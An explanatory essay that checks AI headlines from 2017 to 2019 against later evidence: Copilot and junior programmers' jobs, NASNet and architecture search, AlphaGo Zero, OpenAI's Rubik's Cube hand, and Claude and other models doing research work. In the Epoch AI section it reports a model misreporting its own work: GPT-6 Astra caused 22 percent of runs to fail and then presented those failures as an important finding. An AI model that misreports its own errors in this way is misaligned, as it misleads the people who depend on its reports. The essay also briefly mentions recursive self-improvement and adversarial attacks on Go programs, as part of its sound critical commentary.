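A forecast that AI will "replace coders" is about employment, and a company's share of AI-written code is weak evidence about jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if Claude writes 90 percent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers" to edit, supervise and write the hardest tenth, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. By contrast, the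 social-media company Snap reached 65 percent AI-generated code in April 2026 and immediately cut its planned headcount, Semafor reports. Both responses make economic sense, because cheaper code lets a firm build the same software with fewer people or build more software, as banks opened more branches after the cash machine made each one cheaper.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot early were larger and had been hiring more people before it became available to businesses in January 2023. A simple comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't therefore can't show how AI affects jobs. Copilot could appear to increase hiring only because growing companies were more likely to adopt it.

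Raymond and Dillon used the timing of contract reviews to estimate Copilot's effect on hiring. They studied 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 percent of programmers in the United States and already paid GitHub to store and manage their code. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule fixed before Copilot for businesses existed. The review was a convenient time to add Copilot because the lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. The review date was unrelated to how fast a firm was growing, so any later difference in hiring between firms with early and late reviews probably came from Copilot.

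Hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower at the reviewed firms. But the review changed the decision to buy Copilot at only some of them, since many would have bought it anyway and others did not buy it at all. If the whole effect came from the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, their technical hiring fell by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. This estimate assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot, which looks reasonable because the reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals afterwards.

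Most of the decline was in the hiring of beginners. At the same firms, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. The firms did become choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people with about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. There was no sign that the junior work had moved to India, where many of these firms have engineering centres.

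Departures did not rise, and the firms' total number of technical workers did not change in the first year. The average firm in the study has 8,000 employees, so hiring 16 fewer people a quarter takes years to show in the total. The firms were hiring fewer newcomers but had not yet put existing workers on what Computing called the scrapheap.

The study has important limits. A graduate turned down by a multinational may find work at a smaller company, so a fall in hiring at these firms need not mean fewer programmers overall. The effect on the whole market could also be worse than the effect within these firms, if firms using Copilot took business from competitors that then cut jobs. And the data end in June 2025, when coding agents were only beginning to spread.

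Michels and colleagues cite a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which used data from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025. AI cannot explain all of that decline, because hiring also fell at firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent of the workforce per month in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to the wider slump in these occupations.

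Other studies have found that AI had no effect on employment, or even that employment grew faster. Raymond and Dillon think much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. Those who compare occupations may blame AI for the slump, and those who compare adopters with other firms may credit AI with growth that was already under way. Their explanation is plausible and favours their own design, but a study of one product at large firms can't rule out different effects elsewhere.

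The employment forecast can't be judged yet, because the headline's date is 2040. AI had not replaced programmers by December 2026. So far, established programmers have mostly kept their jobs while beginners have struggled to get one, a narrower change that neither Computing nor the Oak Ridge researchers described. Students may already be reacting. Enrolment in computer science at four-year American colleges fell by 8.1 percent in the 2025–26 academic year. Michels and colleagues warn that firms that stop hiring juniors will run short of senior programmers in five to ten years, just when they need people who can check the code that machines write. Their warning assumes that people will still be needed for this checking. Anthropic now has Claude examine every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot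 site.

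## Google's AI that built a better AI

In December 2017, Computing warned that AI would replace coders by 2040, and other outlets reported that AI had already outdone the people who build it. Slashdot's *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans* repeated a ScienceAlert story taken from the technology site Futurism. According to the story, a Google system named AutoML had created a "child" that "outperformed all of its human-made counterparts". The Independent called this an impressive achievement but said it could "trigger fears about what else AI could create without human involvement".

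The "child" in these stories was NASNet, a neural network that recognises objects in pictures. The term came from Google, which had described AutoML as a "controller" network that proposes the design of a "child" network. ScienceAlert wrote that NASNet spotted objects in live video, though the researchers tested it on still pictures, and misreported a four-point gain in the accuracy of finding objects as "4 percent more efficient". The Independent wrote that the original AI had "trained its creation", but the controller did not train NASNet. The most misleading word was "built", because people had settled most of NASNet's design before the controller ran.

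### What the controller chose

AutoML used neural architecture search, which automatically searches for a neural network's layout among options that people have defined. The idea was old by then. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, dates the use of evolutionary algorithms to design networks to almost three decades earlier.

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues wanted a network that would do well on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. Searching on ImageNet directly would have taken many months, so they used much smaller pictures to search for a small building block, called a cell, and planned to stack copies of the best one into a large network. They needed two kinds of cell, one that keeps the height and width of the data it receives and one that halves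 them.

A cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller makes five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to combine the results by adding them or placing them side by side. The researchers chose the 13 available operations because they were common in networks that people had designed. One is a convolution, which slides a small filter across the picture to detect a pattern. Another is max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch. These rules allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ sequences of choices for a single cell, though many of them describe the same cell.

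The search then repeated four steps:

1. The controller, a small neural network, assigned a probability to every option and drew a design at random according to those probabilities.
2. A computer built a small network from copies of the two cells and trained it for 20 passes through 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories.
3. The trained network classified another 5,000 pictures, and the share it got right became the design's score.
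4. The score served as a reward in reinforcement learning, making the choices behind good designs more likely in the next round.

The search stopped after 20,000 designs. The researchers trained the top 250 more thoroughly and chose the best one. They then decided how many copies of the cells to stack and how wide to make the layers, and trained the resulting network on ImageNet from scratch.

NASNet therefore got only its wiring diagram from the controller. ScienceAlert asked what would stop the parent from "passing down unwanted biases to its child". The controller received scores but no pictures, so it had no biases about the world to pass down. Any such bias in NASNet would have come from the photographs and their labels.

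The search ran on 500 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most neural networks) for four days. This comes to 2,000 GPU-days, or about five and a half years on one chip. A footnote in the paper gives the total as 2,000 GPU-hours, which must be an error, since 500 chips would reach that total in four hours. The Next Web (2017) had written in October that Google's machines "can do in hours what takes the best human programmers weeks or months".

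### Level with the best human design

The usual measure on ImageNet is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is the right category. One Slashdot reader thought NASNet's score meant that it could tell whether something was a kitten about 83 percent of the time, which would be worse than a three-year-old. Another pointed out that "kitten" was only one of a great many possible answers. The paper compares NASNet with the best networks that people had designed:

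| Network | Who designed it | Top-1 accuracy | Multiply-add operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPN-131 | People | 81.5% | 32.0 billion |
| SENet (unpublished at the time) | People | 82.7% | 42.3 billion |
| NASNet, largest version | People and controller | 82.7% | 23.8 billion |
| ShuffleNet, for phones | People | 70.9% | 0.52 billion |
| NASNet, small version | People and controller | 74.0% | 0.56 billion |

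NASNet beat the best published human design by 1.2 points and, according to the paper's abstract, needed 28 percent less computation, though the figures in the table give about 26 percent. But it only tied with SENet, which another group had posted online but not yet formally published. NASNet's real advantage was efficiency. It used 44 percent less computation than SENet, and its small version beat ShuffleNet by 3.1 points with nearly the same amount of computation.

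The claim that NASNet "outperforms any made by humans" was therefore false, though only narrowly. *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (2017), the blog post in which Google announced the result, disclosed the tie, describing NASNet as "on par with the best unpublished result". ScienceAlert and The Independent both mentioned that the 1.2-point lead was over published results, but only after making the broader claim.

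The journalists could also have found the broader claim in the paper's conclusion, which says that NASNet's accuracy "exceeds all human-designed models" in all cases, even though one of the paper's tables shows the tie. Google's blog post was worded more carefully than the paper, unlike many of the press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied.

### Random choices did almost as well

Zoph and colleagues tested how much the controller contributed by replacing it with random search, which gave every option the same probability. They describe the result as "slightly worse" than the controller's in one place, but report in another that the controller's best design was more than one percentage point better on CIFAR-10 after the short training. One point is not negligible on a test where NASNet set the record by only 0.16 points. Still, the researchers concluded that their set of options was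 good enough for random search to do reasonably well.

The Google researchers deserve credit for comparing their method with random search, since *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that many papers in the field left this comparison out. Random search is harder to beat than it sounds. You can expect the best of 100 random designs to be among the top one percent of all the designs available, and the top one percent is very good when people have already excluded most of the bad designs.

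*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with the leading methods of the time. It used the design options from a later system, DARTS, instead of NASNet's, so its results are only indirect evidence about the controller. To save time, all the candidate networks shared one set of weights instead of each being trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the best random design had an average error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.78 percent for DARTS when Li and Talwalkar ran it themselves. Each search took about ten GPU-days. A NASNet of similar size had an error of 2.65 percent, so Google's 2,000 GPU-days may have improved the result, but the two searches differed in too many ways to say how much.

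Li and Talwalkar also tested networks that predict the next word of a text. Random search did slightly better than DARTS in one run and slightly worse in another, and a human-designed network did better than both methods.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, went further and replaced the search with random selection. For each of eight systems, they trained a few designs picked at random from the options the system could choose from, then averaged the results. On CIFAR-10 the eight systems, which all needed far less computing than Google's, scored between 0.5 percent below and 0.7 percent above that average. Among 214 random designs from the DARTS options, the worst classified 96.2 percent of the images correctly and the best 97.6 percent. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations with a deliberately poor set, average accuracy fell by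 only 0.18 points. Changing how they trained the networks changed accuracy by more than three points.

*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey with the same title as the one from 2018, reports that random search does badly when the range of possible designs is very large. A clever search method helps more in those cases, because people have done less to narrow the options in advance.

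People had contributed a great deal to NASNet. They had invented the 13 operations, and the idea of repeating a cell came from successful networks that people had designed. The researchers also devised a new training technique, which randomly switches off more and more of the network's connections as training goes on, and found that it improved NASNet's results significantly. Zoph and colleagues describe their main contribution as "the design of a novel search space", meaning the set of options. Other researchers seem to have agreed, since by 2019 they used this search space more than any other, according to *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019). This was presumably because its restrictions favour good designs.

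The headlines credited the controller with a result that the paper attributed mostly to something people had made. This reporting gap is much wider than the one over SENet. Some journalists came closer. MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (January 2017) suggested that such tools "could take over some work done by AI experts". Feldman (2017) had a headline as bold as any, *Googles Automated AI Tool Surpasses Human Experts*, but began the story by crediting Google's researchers with an improved version of the tool.

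### The transformer

In the same year, other researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that interprets each word in a text by calculating which other words are relevant to it. It became far more important than NASNet. According to Anthropic, every leading AI model in 2026 uses it.

NASNet's controller could not have found the transformer, however long it ran. The transformer depends on an operation called attention, which was not among the 13 operations the controller could use. An architecture search can find combinations of known operations that people have overlooked, but only if people have included those operations in the search.

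Research on architecture search continued, and the 2023 survey drew on about 1,000 papers. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still says random search often matches or beats more elaborate methods on the same computing budget. But the companies behind the best-known models kept the transformer architecture and improved their models largely by training bigger versions on more data.

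AutoML also did not bring machine learning to the general public, which ScienceAlert had hoped it might do. Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, summarised her 2019 talk to a workshop of AutoML researchers in *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML* (2019). She noted that fast.ai had helped all those people without using any methods from the AutoML literature. She was promoting a rival approach, but the number suggests that the difficulty of choosing a network's layout had not been keeping beginners out.

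### Claude as a researcher

AI later began to do AI research, but by a different method. Large language models can now write and run code, read the results and choose what to try next, without being limited to a list of 13 operations. Most of the published evidence on how well they do this comes from the companies that make them.

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This test and the NASNet search both have a fixed goal and an automatic score, which suits a machine that can try many things quickly.

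A more open-ended experiment, also from April 2026, tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of a performance gap they closed, from zero if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor to 100 percent if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, far more than NASNet's controller did. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

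Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic searched its researchers' work sessions with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

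The test includes only moments when Anthropic's researchers were wrong, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. A fair comparison would also include the many occasions when they were right. The rise in five months is more informative than either percentage, although a judge from the same family of models may favour Claude's style of answer. Anthropic thinks people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

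### Epoch AI's staff keep their jobs

The research group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, with less flattering results. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the standards they apply to their colleagues. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average, and all three reviewers would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

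The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. They sometimes made basic errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In September the newsletter Latent Space had reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered this model the automated research intern he had been waiting for. The two assessments are compatible, since a supervisor would expect to catch a mistake like that in an intern's work.

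Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch AI's test is strict, because work that meets most of the requirements still fails. It is also weak evidence about building AI, since making a clear chart is not much like training a network. Anthropic's experiments are closer to the subject of the 2017 headlines, but the company chose and ran them, and it sells the product. Both sets of results suggest that the models do best when someone else has specified exactly what counts as success. The limits of what they can do are changing, though. Epoch AI dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and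 its staff now partly automate that step.

### How early was the headline?

In 2017, a program filled in part of a design that people had drawn up, and the result tied with the best human design. Slashdot's headline was wrong to say that an AI had built a better AI than people could.

The implied forecast might be "Within a few years, AI will design better AI than people can, with little human help." If "a few years" again means some time between 2018 and 2022, the forecast had not come true by December 2026, a gap of at least plus four to plus eight years. A more modest reading is that AI would do a large part of the work of developing new AI while people set the goals. By 2026 that had come true at Anthropic, where Claude was also writing most of the code, so the gap is plus four to plus eight years. The headline was early on both readings, but its general direction was right on the modest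 one.

One Slashdot reader went further in 2017, writing that Google was "using AutoML to design a better AutoML". The reader called this a step toward the singularity, a hypothetical runaway process in which machines keep improving themselves. NASNet could label pictures but could not design anything, and people had designed the controller. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. In 2026 it wrote that "we are not there yet", but that such a system could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

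## Machines said to have taught themselves: AlphaGo Zero and a robot hand

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a program that had become the strongest player of Go, an ancient Chinese board game, without studying any human games. Two years later OpenAI showed a robot hand turning the faces of a Rubik's Cube until each was a single colour. Newspapers described both machines as self-taught, which was nearly true of the Go program but badly misleading about the hand.

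### "No human help"

In *It's able to create knowledge itself*, Sample (2017) wrote in the Guardian that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go in three days "with no human help". The South China Morning Post reprinted the story and added "needs no human teacher" to the headline. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* and Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) had similar headlines. The boldest was Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). AlphaGo Zero used a learning method that people had written, whereas a program that learned to learn would improve its own method.

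Much of this language came from DeepMind. The Guardian's headline uses the words of David Silver, the project's lead researcher. The Independent quotes him as saying that by "not using human expertise in any fashion" his team had removed the constraints of human knowledge. The company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), says that the program "becomes its own teacher". *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the research paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, also uses that phrase, but says the program had no human data, guidance or domain knowledge "beyond game rules". The headlines and Silver's remark leave out the exception for the rules.

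The journalists made some mistakes of their own. Axios wrote that the program learned from "a million random moves", but it played 4.9 million whole games, and its moves were random only at the start. The headline *Google DeepMind's AI teaches itself to beat human players* was wrong about the opponents, because all the matches in the paper were against other programs.

### How the program practised

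In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are far too many possible continuations for a computer to check them all. AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network whose weights were random, and training repeated these steps:

1. The network receives a position and gives every move a probability. It also predicts the winner, on a scale from −1 to 1.
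2. A tree search explores 1,600 continuations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The network judges each new position the search reaches.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one, then does the same for the other side.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the result counts as 1 or −1.
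5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to the actual results.

Suppose the network gives some move a probability of 5 percent, but the search likes what follows and tries the move in 800 of its 1,600 continuations. The network's new target for that move is 50 percent. Next time it will suggest the move more strongly, so the search can spend its effort looking further ahead. The quantity that training reduces is, apart from a term that keeps the weights small:

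error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *v* is the predicted result and *z* is the real one. For each move, *p* is the network's probability and π is the search's, and the second part of the formula is summed over all moves. The first part grows as the predicted result gets further from the real one, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced that network as the source of practice games only if it won more than 55 percent of the 400.

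After three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. It then rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. But it was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn in their first lessons.

### What the score of 100–0 measured

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and won 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same basic method but had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

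AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win does not show how much the program gained by ignoring human games, because the two opponents also differed in other ways. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same data, a newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the old program's two networks into one added about 600 more. People devised both changes, and a lead of 1,200 points would be enough to win nearly every game.

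In a better test, DeepMind trained the same network design on the moves of human experts. This version predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day of training. The headlines were right on the narrow claim that a machine could do without human examples.

People still supplied a good deal, which the paper lists. The program was given the complete rules, so it could compute exactly what position would follow any move. The researchers chose a scoring system that can determine a winner even if the players stop before settling their borders. They arranged the network's input like a Go board and built in the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. They also took the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search on a preliminary run. Training then ran without human intervention.

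### A hand that followed instructions

According to a Washington Post headline in October 2019, the hand had learned to solve the puzzle "on its own", as a person would. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* made much the same claim, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI uses new simulation technique to teach a robot* (2019) described the hand as working out the puzzle "without instructions from a human". Other outlets were warier, including the BBC, whose headline was *Robot hand solves Rubik's cube, but not the grand challenge*.

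A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out how to solve the cube and sent the robot hand one move at a time. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the cube to put another face on top. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) states that the problem it addressed was "sensing and control" and that existing software easily finds the solution. Science World, a magazine for schools, nevertheless told children that the strategies the AI had learned let the robot solve the cube in just 20 moves.

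OpenAI used the word "solve", while journalists added "on its own" and "taught itself". OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), describes researchers training two neural networks and names Kociemba's algorithm as the source of the solution steps. But a reader who saw only the title would naturally think the achievement was working out the puzzle rather than manipulating the cube.

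### Thirteen thousand years of practice

The system learned only how to handle the cube. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and another moved the fingers. The researchers trained both entirely in simulation, because trial and error on a real hand would have taken far too long and worn it out. They rewarded the simulated hand for getting closer to each goal, gave it 5 extra points for reaching one and took away 20 for dropping the cube.

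A simulated hand never behaves quite like a real one, because friction, the stretch of the tendons and the slight give of the cube are all hard to measure. OpenAI therefore varied the simulation so widely that the real world might look to the network like one more variation. Training started with a single version of the simulation, based on measurements of the real hand. The system then took one setting at a time, such as the size of the cube, set it to the edge of its current range and tested the network. The range widened if the network did well and shrank if it did badly. By the end of training, the cube measured anything from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity ranged from about 60 to 140 percent of its real strength.

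Training the robot hand took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and the practice added up to about 13,000 years. The Next Web reported "more than 10,000 hours", which is too low by a factor of about 11,000. Unlike DeepMind's team, the researchers intervened throughout, changing the network, the simulation and the training settings.

They then gave each version of the system ten attempts on the real hand. For convenience, they had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled one. A full scramble took 43 steps (26 quarter turns and 17 flips), and half a scramble took 22.

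| How the simulation varied | How the system tracked the faces | Average steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by people, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, months, second-best version | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, months, best version | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
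| Automatic, months, best version | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's announcement gives the success rate as 60 percent, and "only 20%" for a "maximally difficult" scramble. The paper calls that scramble "fair" because it came from the method that official competitions use. Both descriptions are defensible, since no cube needs more than 26 quarter turns and almost all need fewer. The 20 percent figure comes from only two successes in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 56 percent.

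Each movement was more reliable than the low figures suggest. If all 43 steps were equally likely to succeed, a 20 percent chance of finishing would mean that each step worked about 96 percent of the time. To finish 99 times out of 100, the hand would need to get each step right about 99.98 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any robot doing a chore with many steps.

The hand also kept working in conditions that were not part of its training, such as wearing a rubber glove, having fingers tied together or being prodded by a toy giraffe. MIT Technology Review reported that it "successfully solved the cube" in such conditions. The paper says only that the hand could still perform several turns and flips, and gives no success rate.

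### Gary Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of misleading the public. According to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019), his main complaint was that the hand relied on an algorithm that could already solve the cube. He also objected to the low success rate and the sensors inside the cube. Marcus called the work impressive, but thought an honest title would have been "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

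Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". The announcement had disclosed the algorithm, and a footnote explained that the team had concentrated on perception and dexterity because they were still difficult for machines. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, told Marcus that the team had results without the sensors, though weaker ones. Marcus answered that without sensors the success rate on a fully scrambled cube was zero, which Zaremba denied.

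The claim was true in the published tests. Using only cameras, the hand completed none of its ten full scrambles, but it did complete two half scrambles, which Zaremba may have had in mind.

Marcus was also right about the title, although a clearer one might have reflected better on OpenAI. Computers had been finding solutions to the cube for years, and a purpose-built machine from MIT could solve one in 0.38 seconds. As The Next Web pointed out, a hand that can turn an object without dropping it is a much greater achievement. Wiltz defended OpenAI but repeated the misunderstanding that had started the argument, saying that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube".

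### From Go to mathematical proof

Meyer (2017) suggested in *Google's New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone* that AlphaGo Zero could be an early sign of algorithms with skills that people lack. DeepMind hoped to apply similar methods to protein folding, energy use and new materials.

By the end of 2017 a successor, AlphaZero, had also mastered chess and shogi, and in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to plan without the rules built into its search. In 2022 AlphaTensor treated a mathematical problem as a game, scoring higher when it multiplied two grids of numbers in fewer steps. Without human examples, it found a way to multiply 4-by-4 grids in binary arithmetic with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best method known at the time.

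In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which generated its own training games, it had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories.

Self-play also left blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned by self-play. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. A strong amateur then learned its method and used it against KataGo without a computer's help.

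Reward-driven learning had its widest effect on language models, in subjects where a computer can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, described a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics or programming problem. Simple programs compared its final answers with the known ones or ran its code against tests, and training made the successful attempts more likely. This training used no worked solutions. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

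The "Zero" in the name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random numbers. DeepSeek instead began with a model that had already trained on trillions of words and word fragments, largely written by people, and could already solve some of the problems.

Proofs are harder to check than final answers, unless they are written in a language such as Lean that lets a computer verify every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model, which had also started from human text. It treated a proof that Lean accepted much like a won game. After people translated the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard.

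The implied forecast of 2017 might be that programs that learn without human examples would make discoveries outside games within a few years. If that meant between 2018 and 2022, AlphaTensor fulfilled it zero to four years late, though only for a narrow kind of problem. Some readers must have expected AI in general to stop needing human knowledge. That broader forecast is at least four to eight years late, because the leading models of 2026 still learn from human writing first.

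### Robots in other people's kitchens

OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that its approach would lead to general-purpose robots that could adapt to places such as a home kitchen. Marcin Andrychowicz, one of the researchers, thought most other objects "won't be much more complicated" than a Rubik's Cube. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, disagreed. He saw "a huge amount of engineering" behind each new task, and said that even mopping a floor involves more kinds of mop, spill and floor than anyone could reasonably simulate.

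Berenson was closer to being right. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and Zaremba explained that research moved faster in fields with plenty of data. Many later robots have learned mainly by imitating people, often with help from a model trained on text and pictures from the web. Google DeepMind's RT-2 worked this way in 2023. It succeeded in 62 percent of trials with objects and settings that were new to the robot, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor.

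Robots have done better at short chores in unfamiliar homes. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Etukuru, Naka and colleagues trained robots on human demonstrations of five tasks, including opening drawers and picking up napkins. The robots succeeded 90 percent of the time on average in places they had never seen, counting second attempts made after another AI model judged the first a failure. At that rate, a robot doing ten such tasks in a row would complete all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

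Long chores remain much harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a simulated home, and the winning entry scored 26 percent, even with credit for partly finished work. Robots have probably improved in the year since.

The implied forecast for October 2019 might be "Within a few years, robots will handle everyday objects reliably in ordinary homes." That suggests a date between 2020 and 2024. If a few short chores are enough, the forecast came true in 2024, a gap of zero to plus four years. If the forecast means the general-purpose helper that OpenAI had in mind, robots were still far from it at the end of 2025, so the gap is at least plus two to six years.

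### Why practice worked better on a board

A computer programmed with the rules of Go can simulate the game perfectly, so a practice game is no different from a real one. AlphaGo Zero needed only about 0.4 seconds for each move in these games. The computer can also use the rules to determine the winner with almost no computation.

OpenAI's tests show how much harder it is to simulate a hand. In an easier task, the hand had to turn a solid block to one position after another, up to 50 times in a row. A network trained with manually set variations averaged 42.5 turns in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The best network, trained with the widest automatically set variations, averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand. The camera system, when trained without any variation, also did much worse in reality, misjudging the cube's orientation by 129 degrees, compared with 4 degrees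 in simulation.

Testing on a real robot is also slow, so Akkaya and colleagues tried only seven networks on the block task, with ten attempts each. DeepMind could play 400 games just to decide whether to replace one network with the next.

A simulator and an automatic score are not enough, since the BEHAVIOR Challenge had both and was still hard. A learner also has to succeed now and then, because it can't learn from a reward it never receives. Self-play in Go ensures this, because one player wins even when both move at random. DeepSeek's model could already solve about one contest problem in six. But a robot that moves at random will almost never tidy a kitchen, however often it tries. Akkaya and colleagues similarly suspected that their robot hand would never learn if the simulation varied too much from the start.

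Human demonstrations can get a robot past that point, and practice can then improve its performance. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported on π*0.6, a model that learned from demonstrations, its own attempts on real robots, and people who stepped in to correct it. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the extra training more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

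## Facebook's chatbots and what studies of AI coverage found

Facebook's chatbots, like AlphaGo Zero and the robot hand, learned from rewards. In June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, Facebook researchers announced that they had trained the bots to haggle. In some of the experiments, the bots' English had turned into gibberish. By the end of July, news outlets in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down for inventing their own language. One headline described the engineers as panicking, but they had not panicked.

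### Haggling over books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a bargaining game for two players. Both see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to agree in ordinary English on who gets what. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth, with values that always total 10 points. The lists differ, so a deal can suit both sides, though they can't both score 10. If the players fail to agree, or record different versions of the deal, both score zero.

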